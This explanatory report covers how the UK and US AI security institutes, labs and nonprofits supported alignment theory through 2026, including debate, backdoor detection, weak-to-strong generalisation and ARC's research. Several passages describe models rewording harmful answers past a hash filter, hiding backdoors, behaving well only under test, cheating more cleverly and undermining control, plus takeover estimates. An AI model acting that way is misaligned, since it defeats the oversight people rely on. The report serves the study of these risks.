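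Another set of questions concerns models that are only partly understood. Researchers may one day be able to draw a small diagram of how a model's main components interact, while some components remain black boxes. Existing proofs that some backdoors are undetectable rely on hiding them with cryptography, and encryption usually needs large circuits. UK AISI therefore asks whether those proofs still hold when the top-level diagram is small.

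The fund also wants better ways to stop a model from choosing harmful answers among many correct ones. A model can get around a restriction on wording by rephrasing its answer. Suppose a filter runs each answer through a hash function, which turns text into an unpredictable number, and accepts only one number in 1,024. The model can reword a harmful answer about a thousand times, keeping the harmful part, until one version passes. A useful restriction would have to apply to the substance of an answer instead of its wording, and nobody yet knows how to separate the two.

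UK AISI asks for proofs of both success and failure for a wider class of games, in which a weak but trusted checker questions a stronger system. If a proof showed that no such game could guarantee safety on some practical task, developers would know not to rely on one for that task.

These are open-ended mathematical questions, and theorists can work on most of them with pen and paper. Grant-holders don't have to defend debate, so the programme could continue even if debate turned out not to work. It is unclear how many of the 60 projects addressed these questions.

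### Irving on the limits of current knowledge

Irving funded theory because he thought researchers understood machine learning too poorly to make confident predictions about it. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, he argued that anyone who is 99% sure that AI progress will, or won't, meet major obstacles is probably wrong. He thought existing methods might well keep scaling, with ordinary improvements replacing them where they didn't.

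Irving was equally uncertain about safety. He said AI companies typically plan to combine monitoring, safety training and tools for looking inside models, and rely on these until AI systems can do safety research themselves. He thought this might work, but he didn't expect it to give very high reliability, and he thought nobody would know with confidence that it would work until it had.

Irving's main worry was that the safeguards might all fail for the same reason. Suppose a model has 100 kinds of bad behaviour, and its developer's monitoring can detect 90 of them. If the developer trains those 90 away, the monitoring will find nothing, even though the other ten remain. Other safeguards would help only if they could catch what the monitoring misses. Irving acknowledged that training might generalise well enough to remove most of the hidden problems too. But without a theory of when it does,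 developers can't distinguish a model that has improved from one whose remaining faults they can't detect.

Irving also pointed to a gap in what researchers know about AI agents that run for a long time. Such an agent saves notes for itself, and may drift into a bad state and stay there because its notes keep bringing it back. Researchers would like to know what causes this and what would reliably return the agent to normal. Irving estimated that people had spent perhaps ten person-years in total on the question so far, and thought it might well be tractable.

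Still, he was fairly optimistic that alignment has a solution. In the theory of computer security, the defender usually wins if they can design the rules, and much of his work applies that intuition to machine learning. He conceded that practical security often looks nothing like this, and that people may not find the solution in time.

The alignment team had chosen to work mainly on honesty, which means getting models to report what they know without deceiving people. Irving considered this the most important part of the problem for the team to take on, and a suitable one for a government body. Work on honesty leaves aside harder political questions, such as whose values an AI system should follow.

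By November 2026 the institute was giving the Prime Minister a similar assessment. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) briefed him on the growing risks. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their view that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. That lack of evidence is a good argument for paying theorists. Burnham responded mainly with diplomacy and an offer to test more models.

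### Theory beside model testing

*Our Research Agenda* set out the AI Security Institute's priorities. The institute wants to inform officials about AI risks, turn its findings into international standards, and test models for the companies that build them. The agenda begins with six areas of risk, including cyber misuse, crime and autonomous systems, and then covers research on better measurement. The cyber team alone had built more than 80 automated tests.

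Testing gives ministers results they can use quickly. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, drew on two years of tests. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* recounts that the institute's testers found a general way around one model's safeguards in minutes, but needed several hours for a later model. A minister can explain that improvement much more easily than the value of spending a year of someone's time on correcting the definition of stability.

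The institute publishes no breakdown of its effort between theory and testing, but three rough measures point the same way.

| Measure | Alignment theory | Model testing |
|---|---|---|
| Seven research areas the institute listed in June 2026 | Part of one, alignment | Three or four |
| Seven posts and featured items from 2026 | None | Four, including tools for testing |
| About 100 technical staff | At least five people | Probably the majority |

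The second row combines four posts that the AI Security Institute published in May and June with three items on its home page in October. They include a comparison of open and closed models' hacking skills and a study of how chatbots persuade people. Three are about partnerships with governments and companies. Seven items are a small sample, and the result depends on the months chosen. In May and June 2025, for example, the alignment team published at least five pieces on debate and related theory.

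The staff figure counts only Irving, Buhl, Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Holness-Tofts, not all of whom worked on theory full-time. There may have been others. A fair guess is that theory took 5–10% of the institute's technical effort in 2025 and model testing at least half, with the rest going to work such as safeguards and control. In November 2025 Irving advertised for researchers to study whether models are likely to attempt dangerous actions. This is also a form of testing, so the advert fits the estimate, though one advert can't support a percentage.

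The institute supported theory mostly by funding outside researchers rather than through its own staff. The first round of Alignment Project grants was worth about 40% of the institute's annual budget, though it covers several fields, pays for more than theory and includes money from outside government.

Even Irving had limited time for research. He told The Cognitive Revolution that his job was mostly meetings, talking to people and advising on research. He also had to speak as a civil servant, and he declined to put a number on the chance of catastrophe, discuss how soon very powerful AI might arrive, or give details of the institute's access to models. He still published mathematics, but his role limited what he could say about why it was urgent.

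The institute's other duties were still growing in late 2026. 10 Downing Street announced that it would publish details of new international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami, and that Burnham was offering the institute's expertise to AI companies and other countries. This work requires senior technical staff, including people who might otherwise work on alignment.

### Access to companies' models

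The institute can test a company's unreleased model only if the company agrees. Irving thought the voluntary system was working "decently well" because companies had made public commitments and got something in return. When the institute's testers find a way around a model's safeguards, they tell the company before publishing, so it has time to fix the flaw.

This access does not give the institute's researchers information about how companies build and train their leading models, according to the New York Times report in The Indian Express. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. But in September Anthropic disclosed that it had not shared a newer version, Claude Mythos 5.1, with any security body outside the United States, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance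 AI "could kill all humans"*.

The opposition politician Ed Davey raised the matter at Prime Minister's Questions. In the reply quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*, Burnham spoke generally about AI's risks and benefits for national security. The Cabinet Office said that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the previous week, before its public release. The voluntary system had not collapsed, since only one company had withheld one model, but the institute could not make Anthropic share it.

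The loss of Mythos 5.1 makes almost no difference to complexity theory. A theorem about prover-estimator debate doesn't depend on which models the institute can test, and nobody needs a secret model to study backdoors in general. Small experiments can use open models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect and change. Irving said the institute's model transparency team often preferred them for that reason.

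To check the safety case's claims about training, however, the institute would need training records and the ability to run further training. Early access to a finished model provides neither, so the institute lacked both for Mythos in April as well.

The decision could still affect theorists through the budget. The theory team relies on the institute's funding, and ministers value the institute largely for its knowledge of the newest models. If more companies withheld their models, ministers would have less reason to fund the institute, even if its theoretical work was good.

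## The US institute and its scalable-oversight researchers, 2025 to 2026

The US institute had far less money than its British counterpart and no known team of theorists. Between February 2025 and November 2026 it lost three directors, changed its name twice and stopped publishing evaluations of AI models. Christiano worked there throughout, although his role shrank. Collin Burns, who had done research on scalable oversight, became or nearly became director for a few days in April 2026.

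### From safety to innovation

President Biden had directed the Commerce Department to create the institute, so its position was weak when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the next month. In June the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complaining of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. Lutnick said the center would evaluate and enhance American innovation in commercial AI while making sure the systems stayed secure.

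Lutnick presented the new name as a break with the past, whereas Kyle had promised four months earlier that the British institute's work would not change. The American center was expected to turn from safety to speeding up AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), but it kept testing models. It published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and asked for comments on how to deploy AI agents securely. Some staff left, though it isn't clear how many.

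We can therefore infer little from the new name about how theory fared. The institute's published plans had always centred on testing, and testing for national-security risks was the part of its work the new administration wanted to keep.

### What Collin Burns worked on

Burns is known for two papers on supervising models that know more than their supervisors. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), which he wrote with three colleagues, addresses the problem that ARC calls eliciting latent knowledge. Burns and his colleagues looked for the truth in a model's internal activity and ignored its output, whereas debate makes a model argue.

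They gave the model a statement and its negation, such as "Lyon is in France" and "Lyon is not in France". For each one, a small program called a probe turned the model's internal activity into a probability that the statement was true. Nobody told the probe which statements were true. It only had to make the two probabilities add up to 1 and avoid sitting on the fence. If the probabilities are *p*₁ and *p*₂, training makes this penalty as small as possible:

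(*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1)² + min(*p*₁, *p*₂)².

If a probe gives a probability of 0.9 that Lyon is in France and 0.1 that it isn't, the penalty is 0.01. The penalty is 0.25 if both probabilities are 0.5, and 1.45 if both are 0.9, because they contradict each other. Across six models and ten sets of questions, this method was on average 4% more accurate than asking the models directly. It also stayed accurate when the prompt encouraged a model to give wrong answers.

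The weakness is that features other than truth also flip when someone negates a statement. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that arbitrary features can satisfy the same conditions. In their experiments, the probe sometimes picked up the opinion of a character mentioned in the prompt. ARC had raised the same worry with its example of the stolen diamond.

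By 2023 Burns was at OpenAI, where he led the work on *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. People who supervise a superhuman system will give it some wrong labels. Nobody can yet test how such a system would learn from those labels, so the team trained a large model on a small model's labels, mistakes included. The large model might copy the mistakes, or it might learn the intended task and outperform the small model.

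The team measured how much of the gap between the two models the student recovered. For example, if the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the large model would reach 90% with correct labels, a student that reaches 84% has recovered 80% of the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. To get this result, the researchers had to reward GPT-4 for being confident in its own answers when they differed from its supervisor's. The student recovered much less when it had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to how companies train their models to behave well.

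Debate is meant to improve the supervisor's judgement, while this approach relies on the student to generalise well from a poor supervisor. It has no theorem comparable to those for debate. The team acknowledged that human errors may be easier for a strong model to learn than a small model's errors, because the strong model has been trained on so much human writing.

Both lines of research would help a body that tests models. A low score on a dangerous task is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. A way of detecting a model's knowledge without relying on its answers would help testers check whether it did.

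### Burns's removal

According to all the reports, the Commerce Department picked Burns to lead the center in April 2026, but Chris Fall got the job instead. The reports differ on what happened in between.

According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, The Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Axios reported that he held the job for four days. Anthropic was then in a legal fight with the administration. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a risk to the military's supply chain.

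Mitchell, who covers the White House for the conservative Daily Signal, gave a milder account, in which Burns never became director and so was not fired. Her sources said he was still being onboarded when the department selected Fall. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

The two accounts differ less than they seem to, since the first four days of a government job are likely to be onboarding. Mitchell's article also carries a note that it originally said Burns would leave the center, which would be odd if he had not yet started. The accounts disagree mainly about the reason. The department gave none, and Mitchell herself pointed out that the appointment would have been significant because of Anthropic's dispute with the administration. The Post's explanation fits the circumstances better, though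 none of these reports quotes an official confirming it. It is also strange that the White House needed to find out, since Burns's LinkedIn profile showed that he had been at Anthropic since December 2024.

Nothing suggests that officials objected to Burns's research, whereas the 2024 row over Christiano was about his views. But the effect on recruitment could be worse, because much of the research on scalable oversight has come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A government that treats work for one of them as disqualifying will rule out many of the people who know the subject. The National Security Agency was meanwhile using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, according to an Axios report that Mitchell cites.

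### Chris Fall's three months

Fall had spent his career managing government science. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research, and most recently spent nearly four years at MITRE, a technical research nonprofit. A Commerce spokesperson said he would bring the scientific leadership needed to evaluate frontier models and advance technical standards.

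In early May the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Commerce said the center would do "targeted research" as well as evaluations, but described the purpose as assessing what models could do and improving AI security.

Fall resigned in July. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) first reported the resignation on 20 July, and the department confirmed it the same day. Arvind Raman, who had been sworn in as head of NIST three weeks earlier, became acting director. Axios' *Scoop* quotes no explanation from Fall. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, but in April the department had announced Fall as the center's "next Director" without saying so. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* counted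 him as the third head of AI testing to leave in about a year, including Burns.

By then other parts of government were taking over some of the work. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a scheme to coordinate reports of cybersecurity weaknesses across federal agencies. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* noted that Commerce was among the participants but that the center was not named.

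### The order to stop publishing

The center's biggest loss of independence came six weeks before Fall resigned. On 9 June 2026, Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed. His unnamed sources said that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials behind the instruction, and that it would apply while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises his article.

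Trump had signed that executive order on 2 June. Companies may voluntarily give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before wider release under the order. It directed the Treasury Secretary and the heads of two security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, and it let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. According to the Journal's sources, some officials believed the order assigned a new group the work that the center was already doing. The center could continue testing and share its results inside government.

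Nearly every later account of the publication order depends on Ramkumar's article. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, cited it as his evidence in a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations*, an entry in an online log of government actions, also gives the Journal as its primary source. When the Journal asked the White House about the order, a spokeswoman replied only that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda.

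The evidence that the center stopped publishing its research is stronger than the evidence for the order. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) stated as fact that publication had stopped. It dated questions from Congress to August, so other members may have written after Budd.

Budd wrote that published evaluations help outside researchers and that the center had used them to show security weaknesses in Chinese models that American businesses might otherwise adopt. The title of his press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), is firmer than the letter, which asked the administration to allow publication "to the extent possible".

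There is a reasonable case for keeping some test results secret, since a detailed account of how well a model attacks computer networks, and of the prompts used, could help an attacker. The case is much weaker for a general score and hardly applies to theory, since an attacker can't use a proof about debate. The reported order covered only model reviews, so it would not have stopped a theorist at the center from publishing. But theorists depend heavily on publication. Outsiders found the error in the main theorem on prover-estimator debate because Brown-Cohen, Irving and their colleagues had made the proof public.

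The institute does not appear to have published any alignment theory in these years. Officials and reporters mention only its model evaluations, including those of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and its standards and guidance. The Standing credits the center with more than 40 published evaluations, though that figure may include tests it never released. News outlets could have missed a mathematical paper, since they are more likely to cover a report on a Chinese rival, but they would probably have noticed a research programme like the UK institute's, with a public agenda and grants.

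### Super intelligence and the White House

In September 2026 Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and government bodies followed. NIST's 2017 topic page, *Super intelligence*, used the new term by the end of that month. The center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) some time between 9 September, when the OpenAI Foundation still used the old name, and 8 November, when the Associated Press used the new one.

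The first renaming removed the word "safety" and came with an announced change of policy. The second seems to have followed the President's vocabulary, and there's no sign that it changed what the center did. In alignment research, "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people, the case that debate and amplification are meant for. Anyone who read the center's new name in that sense would expect a very different organisation.

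In October Trump announced a new body above the center, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy. It would be led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and report to the President and his chief of staff (Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). The following month two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked at the center. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

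Critics fear that officials could alter or bury findings that embarrass technology companies. The informality makes this worse, because if no document sets out who may see or change a report, outsiders can't tell whether anyone has. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, said the administration was treating model safety as a matter of national security and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. In June, his organisation had argued in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that cuts to agencies and the influence of outside interests made the administration hard to trust on AI risks.

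Others think a line to the White House could help the center by giving it standing and perhaps funding, since it had suffered from lacking both. The executive order had given testing work to other agencies, and Gold Eagle had left the center out. Had its staff been closer to the people making those decisions, they might have been able to object. The UK institute also moved closer to the head of government in 2026, but Burnham announced that transfer publicly, and the institute reported to a named department.

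The center's funding has not increased so far. The Associated Press puts its allocation at $10 million a year, the same sum VentureBeat reported for setting up the US institute in 2024 and about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget. If a technical employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. The first round of the UK institute's Alignment Project was worth about three times the center's annual allocation.

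In June, OpenAI called for the government to strengthen the center, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, wants a law to make it a permanent part of NIST. Such a law would make it harder for a Commerce Secretary to close the center or change its mission, but it would not by itself fund theoretical research or stop the White House from asking to see reports first.

It is also unclear what the government wants the center to do. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asked what role government testers would have if the largest companies are encouraged to run their own evaluations or hire outside firms. A company can limit an outside firm's access or stop hiring the firm. Companies also choose whether to give the government access, but government testers have less reason to please them because they don't depend on them for income.

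Testing AI agents is also getting harder. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate them, told the Associated Press that older tests looked only at the end result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. The agent may have made a serious mistake along the way, which testers will miss unless they read every step. People soon can't do that unaided for long runs, so scalable oversight would be useful even to a testing body with no interest in theory. By late 2026 Christiano, the center's best-known expert on the subject, was no longer allowed to advise it on model evaluations.

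### Christiano at ARC and OpenAI

Christiano was head of AI safety from April 2024 until some time in 2026, according to the podcast host Rob Wiblin's introduction in Christiano and Wiblin, and then stayed on as an adviser. He had changed roles by early September, when the OpenAI Foundation called him a senior technical adviser. One undated version of *Paul Christiano*, a profile by the alignment research training programme MATS, lists only the advisory post and says he previously ran ARC. Another undated version lists him as both ARC's executive director and an adviser at the center. He doesn't appear to have said publicly why he stepped down. Wiblin describes ARC's work as a theoretical backup plan in case today's alignment methods fail completely.

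On 9 September he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across the company. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was also joining the company's board. The Foundation says he is a non-voting observer on the company's board, and it is the more reliable source on its own boards. Axios also referred to his government post in the past tense, but the Foundation said he still held it.

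In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) explained why he accepted. He had come to think people might lose control of AI very soon. He argued that companies were close to automating AI research, although full automation could take from several months to several years. Once it happened, each improvement would produce more and better automated researchers, and within six months the field might make more progress in algorithms than it had in nearly a decade. Companies were also training agents to get as much reward as possible, which could lead the agents to undermine human control and hide what they had done. He thought recent incidents showed that this risk was no longer just theoretical.

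He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these were subjective estimates. In lectures later that autumn, he put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50%, assuming developers built the technology as fast and as easily as they could. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable. He joined OpenAI because he believed it could reduce the risk considerably if it "rises to the occasion".

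The center tests OpenAI's models, which creates a clear conflict of interest. The Foundation says that Christiano, as a government adviser, will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The second recusal is necessary because a report on a competitor, favourable or not, also affects OpenAI. This strict rule excludes him from the center's main activity. It is less clear how the rule applies to general standards. Guidance on how to test for dangerous capabilities would bind no company in particular, but OpenAI would have a large stake in its content.

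Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported a broader criticism, that AI companies were hiring a succession of senior officials to influence regulation. Recusal doesn't answer that concern, because it limits Christiano's work for the government but doesn't stop him from telling OpenAI how the government works. His case is unusual, though, because he had worked at OpenAI long before he worked for the government, and joined the board to oversee the company's safety practices.

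The harshest objection came from another researcher, who commented on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, the version of Christiano's statement posted on the forum LessWrong. The commenter wrote that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the commenter, "to behave in low-integrity ways". The commenter also considered Christiano the main influence on the strategy of Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, and thought it reasonable to cut ties with the centre. Another reader doubted that Christiano still had so much influence.

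Christiano had tried to pre-empt part of this in the statement, writing that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that people should judge every developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. That is a sensible standard, but outsiders will struggle to apply it to the committee if its discussions stay private. His lectures are some evidence that he can still speak freely while on the committee. Speaking for himself, he said that developers should probably slow down now, and that penalising models for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

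Christiano had been much quieter in government. Wiblin, who admires him, complained that he had published little in recent years and was relieved that "the drought" had ended. The LessWrong reader who doubted his influence had the impression that he largely stopped commenting there around the time he took the government job. Neither comment shows that the job was the cause, and Christiano may simply have been busy. Irving also had to watch what he said as a civil servant, but he kept publishing mathematics.

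## Whether government protects theory better than laboratories and nonprofits

Irving published proofs about debate while working for the British government. Christiano does not appear to have published any theory while heading AI safety at the US institute. A government post can therefore protect long theoretical work, but not reliably. Company laboratories and nonprofits have mixed records too.

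Protection means an institution's ability to keep such work funded, staffed, published and free to choose its questions. Outsiders can check it, at least roughly, by asking about:

- money: how long funders have committed it, and who can withdraw it
- time: how long a team can go without a usable result
- choice of problems: who sets the agenda
- publication: whether anyone outside the team can stop a paper
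- commercial independence: whether the institution sells AI or relies on companies that do
- political independence: whether ministers or officials can redirect the work
- access to AI models and computing power
- pay: whether researchers leave for better offers

### Superalignment and Google DeepMind

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people. It publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years, but disbanded the team in May 2024. According to six people familiar with the team's work, cited in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the team never received anything close to that share, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips.

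One of these people said OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% in each of the four years, or 1–2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team had received about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. That may fit the second reading, so the team would have struggled to prove that OpenAI was breaking its promise.

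Kahn's sources said that only one member of the team, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, had enough influence to argue successfully for its computing power. Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and stopped working at the company after Altman returned. Jan Leike, who led the team with him, wrote when he resigned that the team had been "sailing against the wind". Five sources said the shortages of computing power grew worse after the boardroom dispute, while another said the team had faced them from the start. All of these sources except Leike were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

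About 25 people were still on the team. OpenAI moved them into its broader research and, less than ten days later, announced a safety committee led by Altman (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). The committee's first job was to review the company's safeguards, which does not replace the work of a long-term research team. By late August, Fortune (2024) had listed Collin Burns, who had led the work on weak-to-strong generalisation, among the researchers who had left.

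That work was experimental, so the case mainly shows how a company can deny chips to research that needs them. A theorist who works with pen and paper would have been less affected. However, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike by calling for tight feedback and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on testing models in development than on theories about how to make later ones safe.

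Google DeepMind continued to work on debate after Irving, the method's best-known advocate, left. Jonah Brown-Cohen led the work on prover-estimator debate, which supplied the UK institute's main theorem, and colleagues trained a Gemini model by debate in 2026. A commercial company had therefore supported the research for more than two years without Irving.

Outsiders can only infer DeepMind's reasons. A few theorists cost very little for a large AI company. Debate may also be commercially useful, since the Gemini experiment suggested that a critic can stop a model from learning to fool an AI judge. A theory with no such use might have fared worse. Outsiders also see only the projects that produced papers, so they can't tell how many proposals DeepMind's managers turned down.

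### ARC's long shot

ARC, Christiano's nonprofit, has used its freedom to pursue a theory its director expects to fail. ARC wants to predict a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings instead of from tests. Developers usually test a model on a sample of inputs and assume it behaves similarly on the rest. A model that behaves well only when it detects signs of testing would break that assumption.

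*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by an ARC researcher, illustrates the alternative with a problem about prime factors. Each number up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) gets a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average score without checking every number.

Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers at random, of which 520 score +1 and 480 score −1. Ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 0.04. ARC's method presumes that the two scores are equally common and that one number's score reveals nothing about another's, so its starting estimate is 0. The 1,000 checks move that estimate only by their own contribution to the total, 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. If the presumption is right, the true average is typically within about 0.00003 of zero. An estimate from 1,000 samples is typically off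 by about 0.03, roughly a thousand times as much.

The presumption might be wrong, and nobody has proved the part about one score revealing nothing about another. ARC is betting that whenever such an estimate fails, there is a reason that someone could point out and add to the calculation. It hopes to use this on a powerful model in four steps:

1. Watch the model's training and record structure as it forms inside the network.
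2. Turn that structure into advice for a program that estimates the model's behaviour.
3. Combine the program with a description of the inputs the model will meet, and estimate how often it would fail catastrophically.
4. Train the model until that estimate is acceptably low.

ARC thinks it has to watch a network train because the finished network might hide its structure. Most cryptographers believe someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody could learn anything from its code beyond what the program does.

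So far, ARC has a method that beats sampling for a simple kind of neural network with random weights. Trained networks have structure, and ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of how to find and use it. The researcher writes that continued failure there would be "a huge red flag". ARC has also spent little time on what behaviour it would train a model towards. It once hoped to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, but the researcher can't explain how that would work.

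In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano described the plan as two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, but less likely than not that people can find such explanations for neural networks without too much extra work. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of meeting its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He estimates that its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover by a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%. In October he told BetaKit and other outlets that the chance of success was closer to 10% than to 50%, and that the research probably wouldn't fundamentally change people's ability to control AI.

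These are one person's subjective estimates about his own organisation, and nobody can check them. They do show that a nonprofit can choose to pursue work it expects to fail. A minister would find it hard to defend a programme whose director expected it to fail nine times in ten, and a company would have little commercial reason to fund one. Christiano argues that if every safety project with similar resources had the same odds, some would succeed.

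### MIRI gives up most of its theory

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a much older nonprofit, used its freedom to move away from technical research, which had been its main work until about 2022. Its Agent Foundations team studied the mathematics of idealised reasoners, a different subject from debate but just as far from any product.

MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that MIRI would probably prioritize policy and communications over research. MIRI wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. It had become more doubtful that technical work would succeed in time unless policy gave researchers longer. Its leaders had already concluded in 2020 that a research push begun in 2017 had largely failed. One employee disagreed in a footnote, arguing that MIRI's longer-term advantage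 was in research.

The Agent Foundations team left MIRI in 2024. *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reports that MIRI's leaders had considered keeping the team as an independent group that raised its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided to part ways. That August, Abram Demski, one of the team's researchers, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for over a month and had no funding yet. The decision process, grant applications and job-hunting had taken up much of his research time that year.

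A reader of the newsletter had drafted an open letter against the decision but changed their mind after talking to the team, because they thought independent researchers would be freer than a group inside an organisation that had lost hope in the group's work. This was a sensible argument, but a new network for several former members received only small grants, and the researchers were still applying for funding separately.

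Donations had made MIRI financially secure two years after it let its theorists go, but by then it supported only a small amount of technical alignment research. Its December 2025 fundraiser raised $3.4 million, including matching funds, against a target of $6 million. It then received $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Together, these two gifts would fund MIRI for just over a year and a half at its expected 2026 budget of $8 million (MIRI, 2025).

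### Comparing the institutions

The table is partly judgement. Leike, Irving, Christiano, Bourgon and Demski have described the places where they worked, but most of the other entries are inferences from budgets, departures and publications. The entries for universities are based on how academic jobs usually work, because none of the cases here is about a university's own theory team.

| | Company laboratories | Nonprofits | Universities | UK institute | US institute |
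|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Plentiful, but managers can move it at short notice | Depends on a few large donors | Grants, plus permanent posts for some | £66 million a year for all its work | About $10 million a year for all its work |
| Time | Under a year for Superalignment, several years for debate at DeepMind | As long as leaders and donors keep faith | Long for people with permanent posts | About two years of debate theory by mid-2026 | No known theory programme |
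| Choice of problems | Managers decide | Very free, including to abandon theory | Free, within what grants will pay for | Free for Irving, but grants follow the institute's agenda | Mostly testing and standards |
| Publication | The company decides, and DeepMind has published its debate work | Free | Free | Published its theory | Officials reportedly stopped model evaluations |
| Commercial independence | Low | High, unless donors have interests in AI | Varies with funding | No product, but companies help fund its grants | No product, but relies on companies for access |
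| Political independence | Fairly high | High | Fairly high | No formal protection | No formal protection |
| Models and computing | Best | Limited | Limited | Large public computers and voluntary access to models | Voluntary access and little money for computing |
| Pay | Highest | Usually lower | Usually lower | Up to £145,000 for most technical staff | Government pay |

The UK and US institutes differ from each other as much as they differ from the companies. OpenAI and DeepMind differ from each other just as much, as do ARC and MIRI. Government employment is therefore a poor predictor of how well a theorist's work is protected. The UK institute had more money, a mandate for foundational research and a chief scientist who wanted to do theory. The US institute also had a leading theorist, but it gave him testing duties and had a small budget.

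### The case for a government body

Irving argued that even companies that want to put safety first are badly placed to do so. A government institute has no product to ship, so it doesn't have to show that a proof will help sell anything. It can also publish an unfinished safety case and point out its gaps, which a company might hesitate to do for a product it was about to release.

The UK's AI Security Institute also persuaded companies, charities and other public bodies to pay for the same programme. By its own count, the first round of grants drew applications from 466 institutions. Few theory groups could reach so many people outside their own field. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. The first British round came to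 £27 million, about three times as much, although Open Philanthropy makes grants every year.

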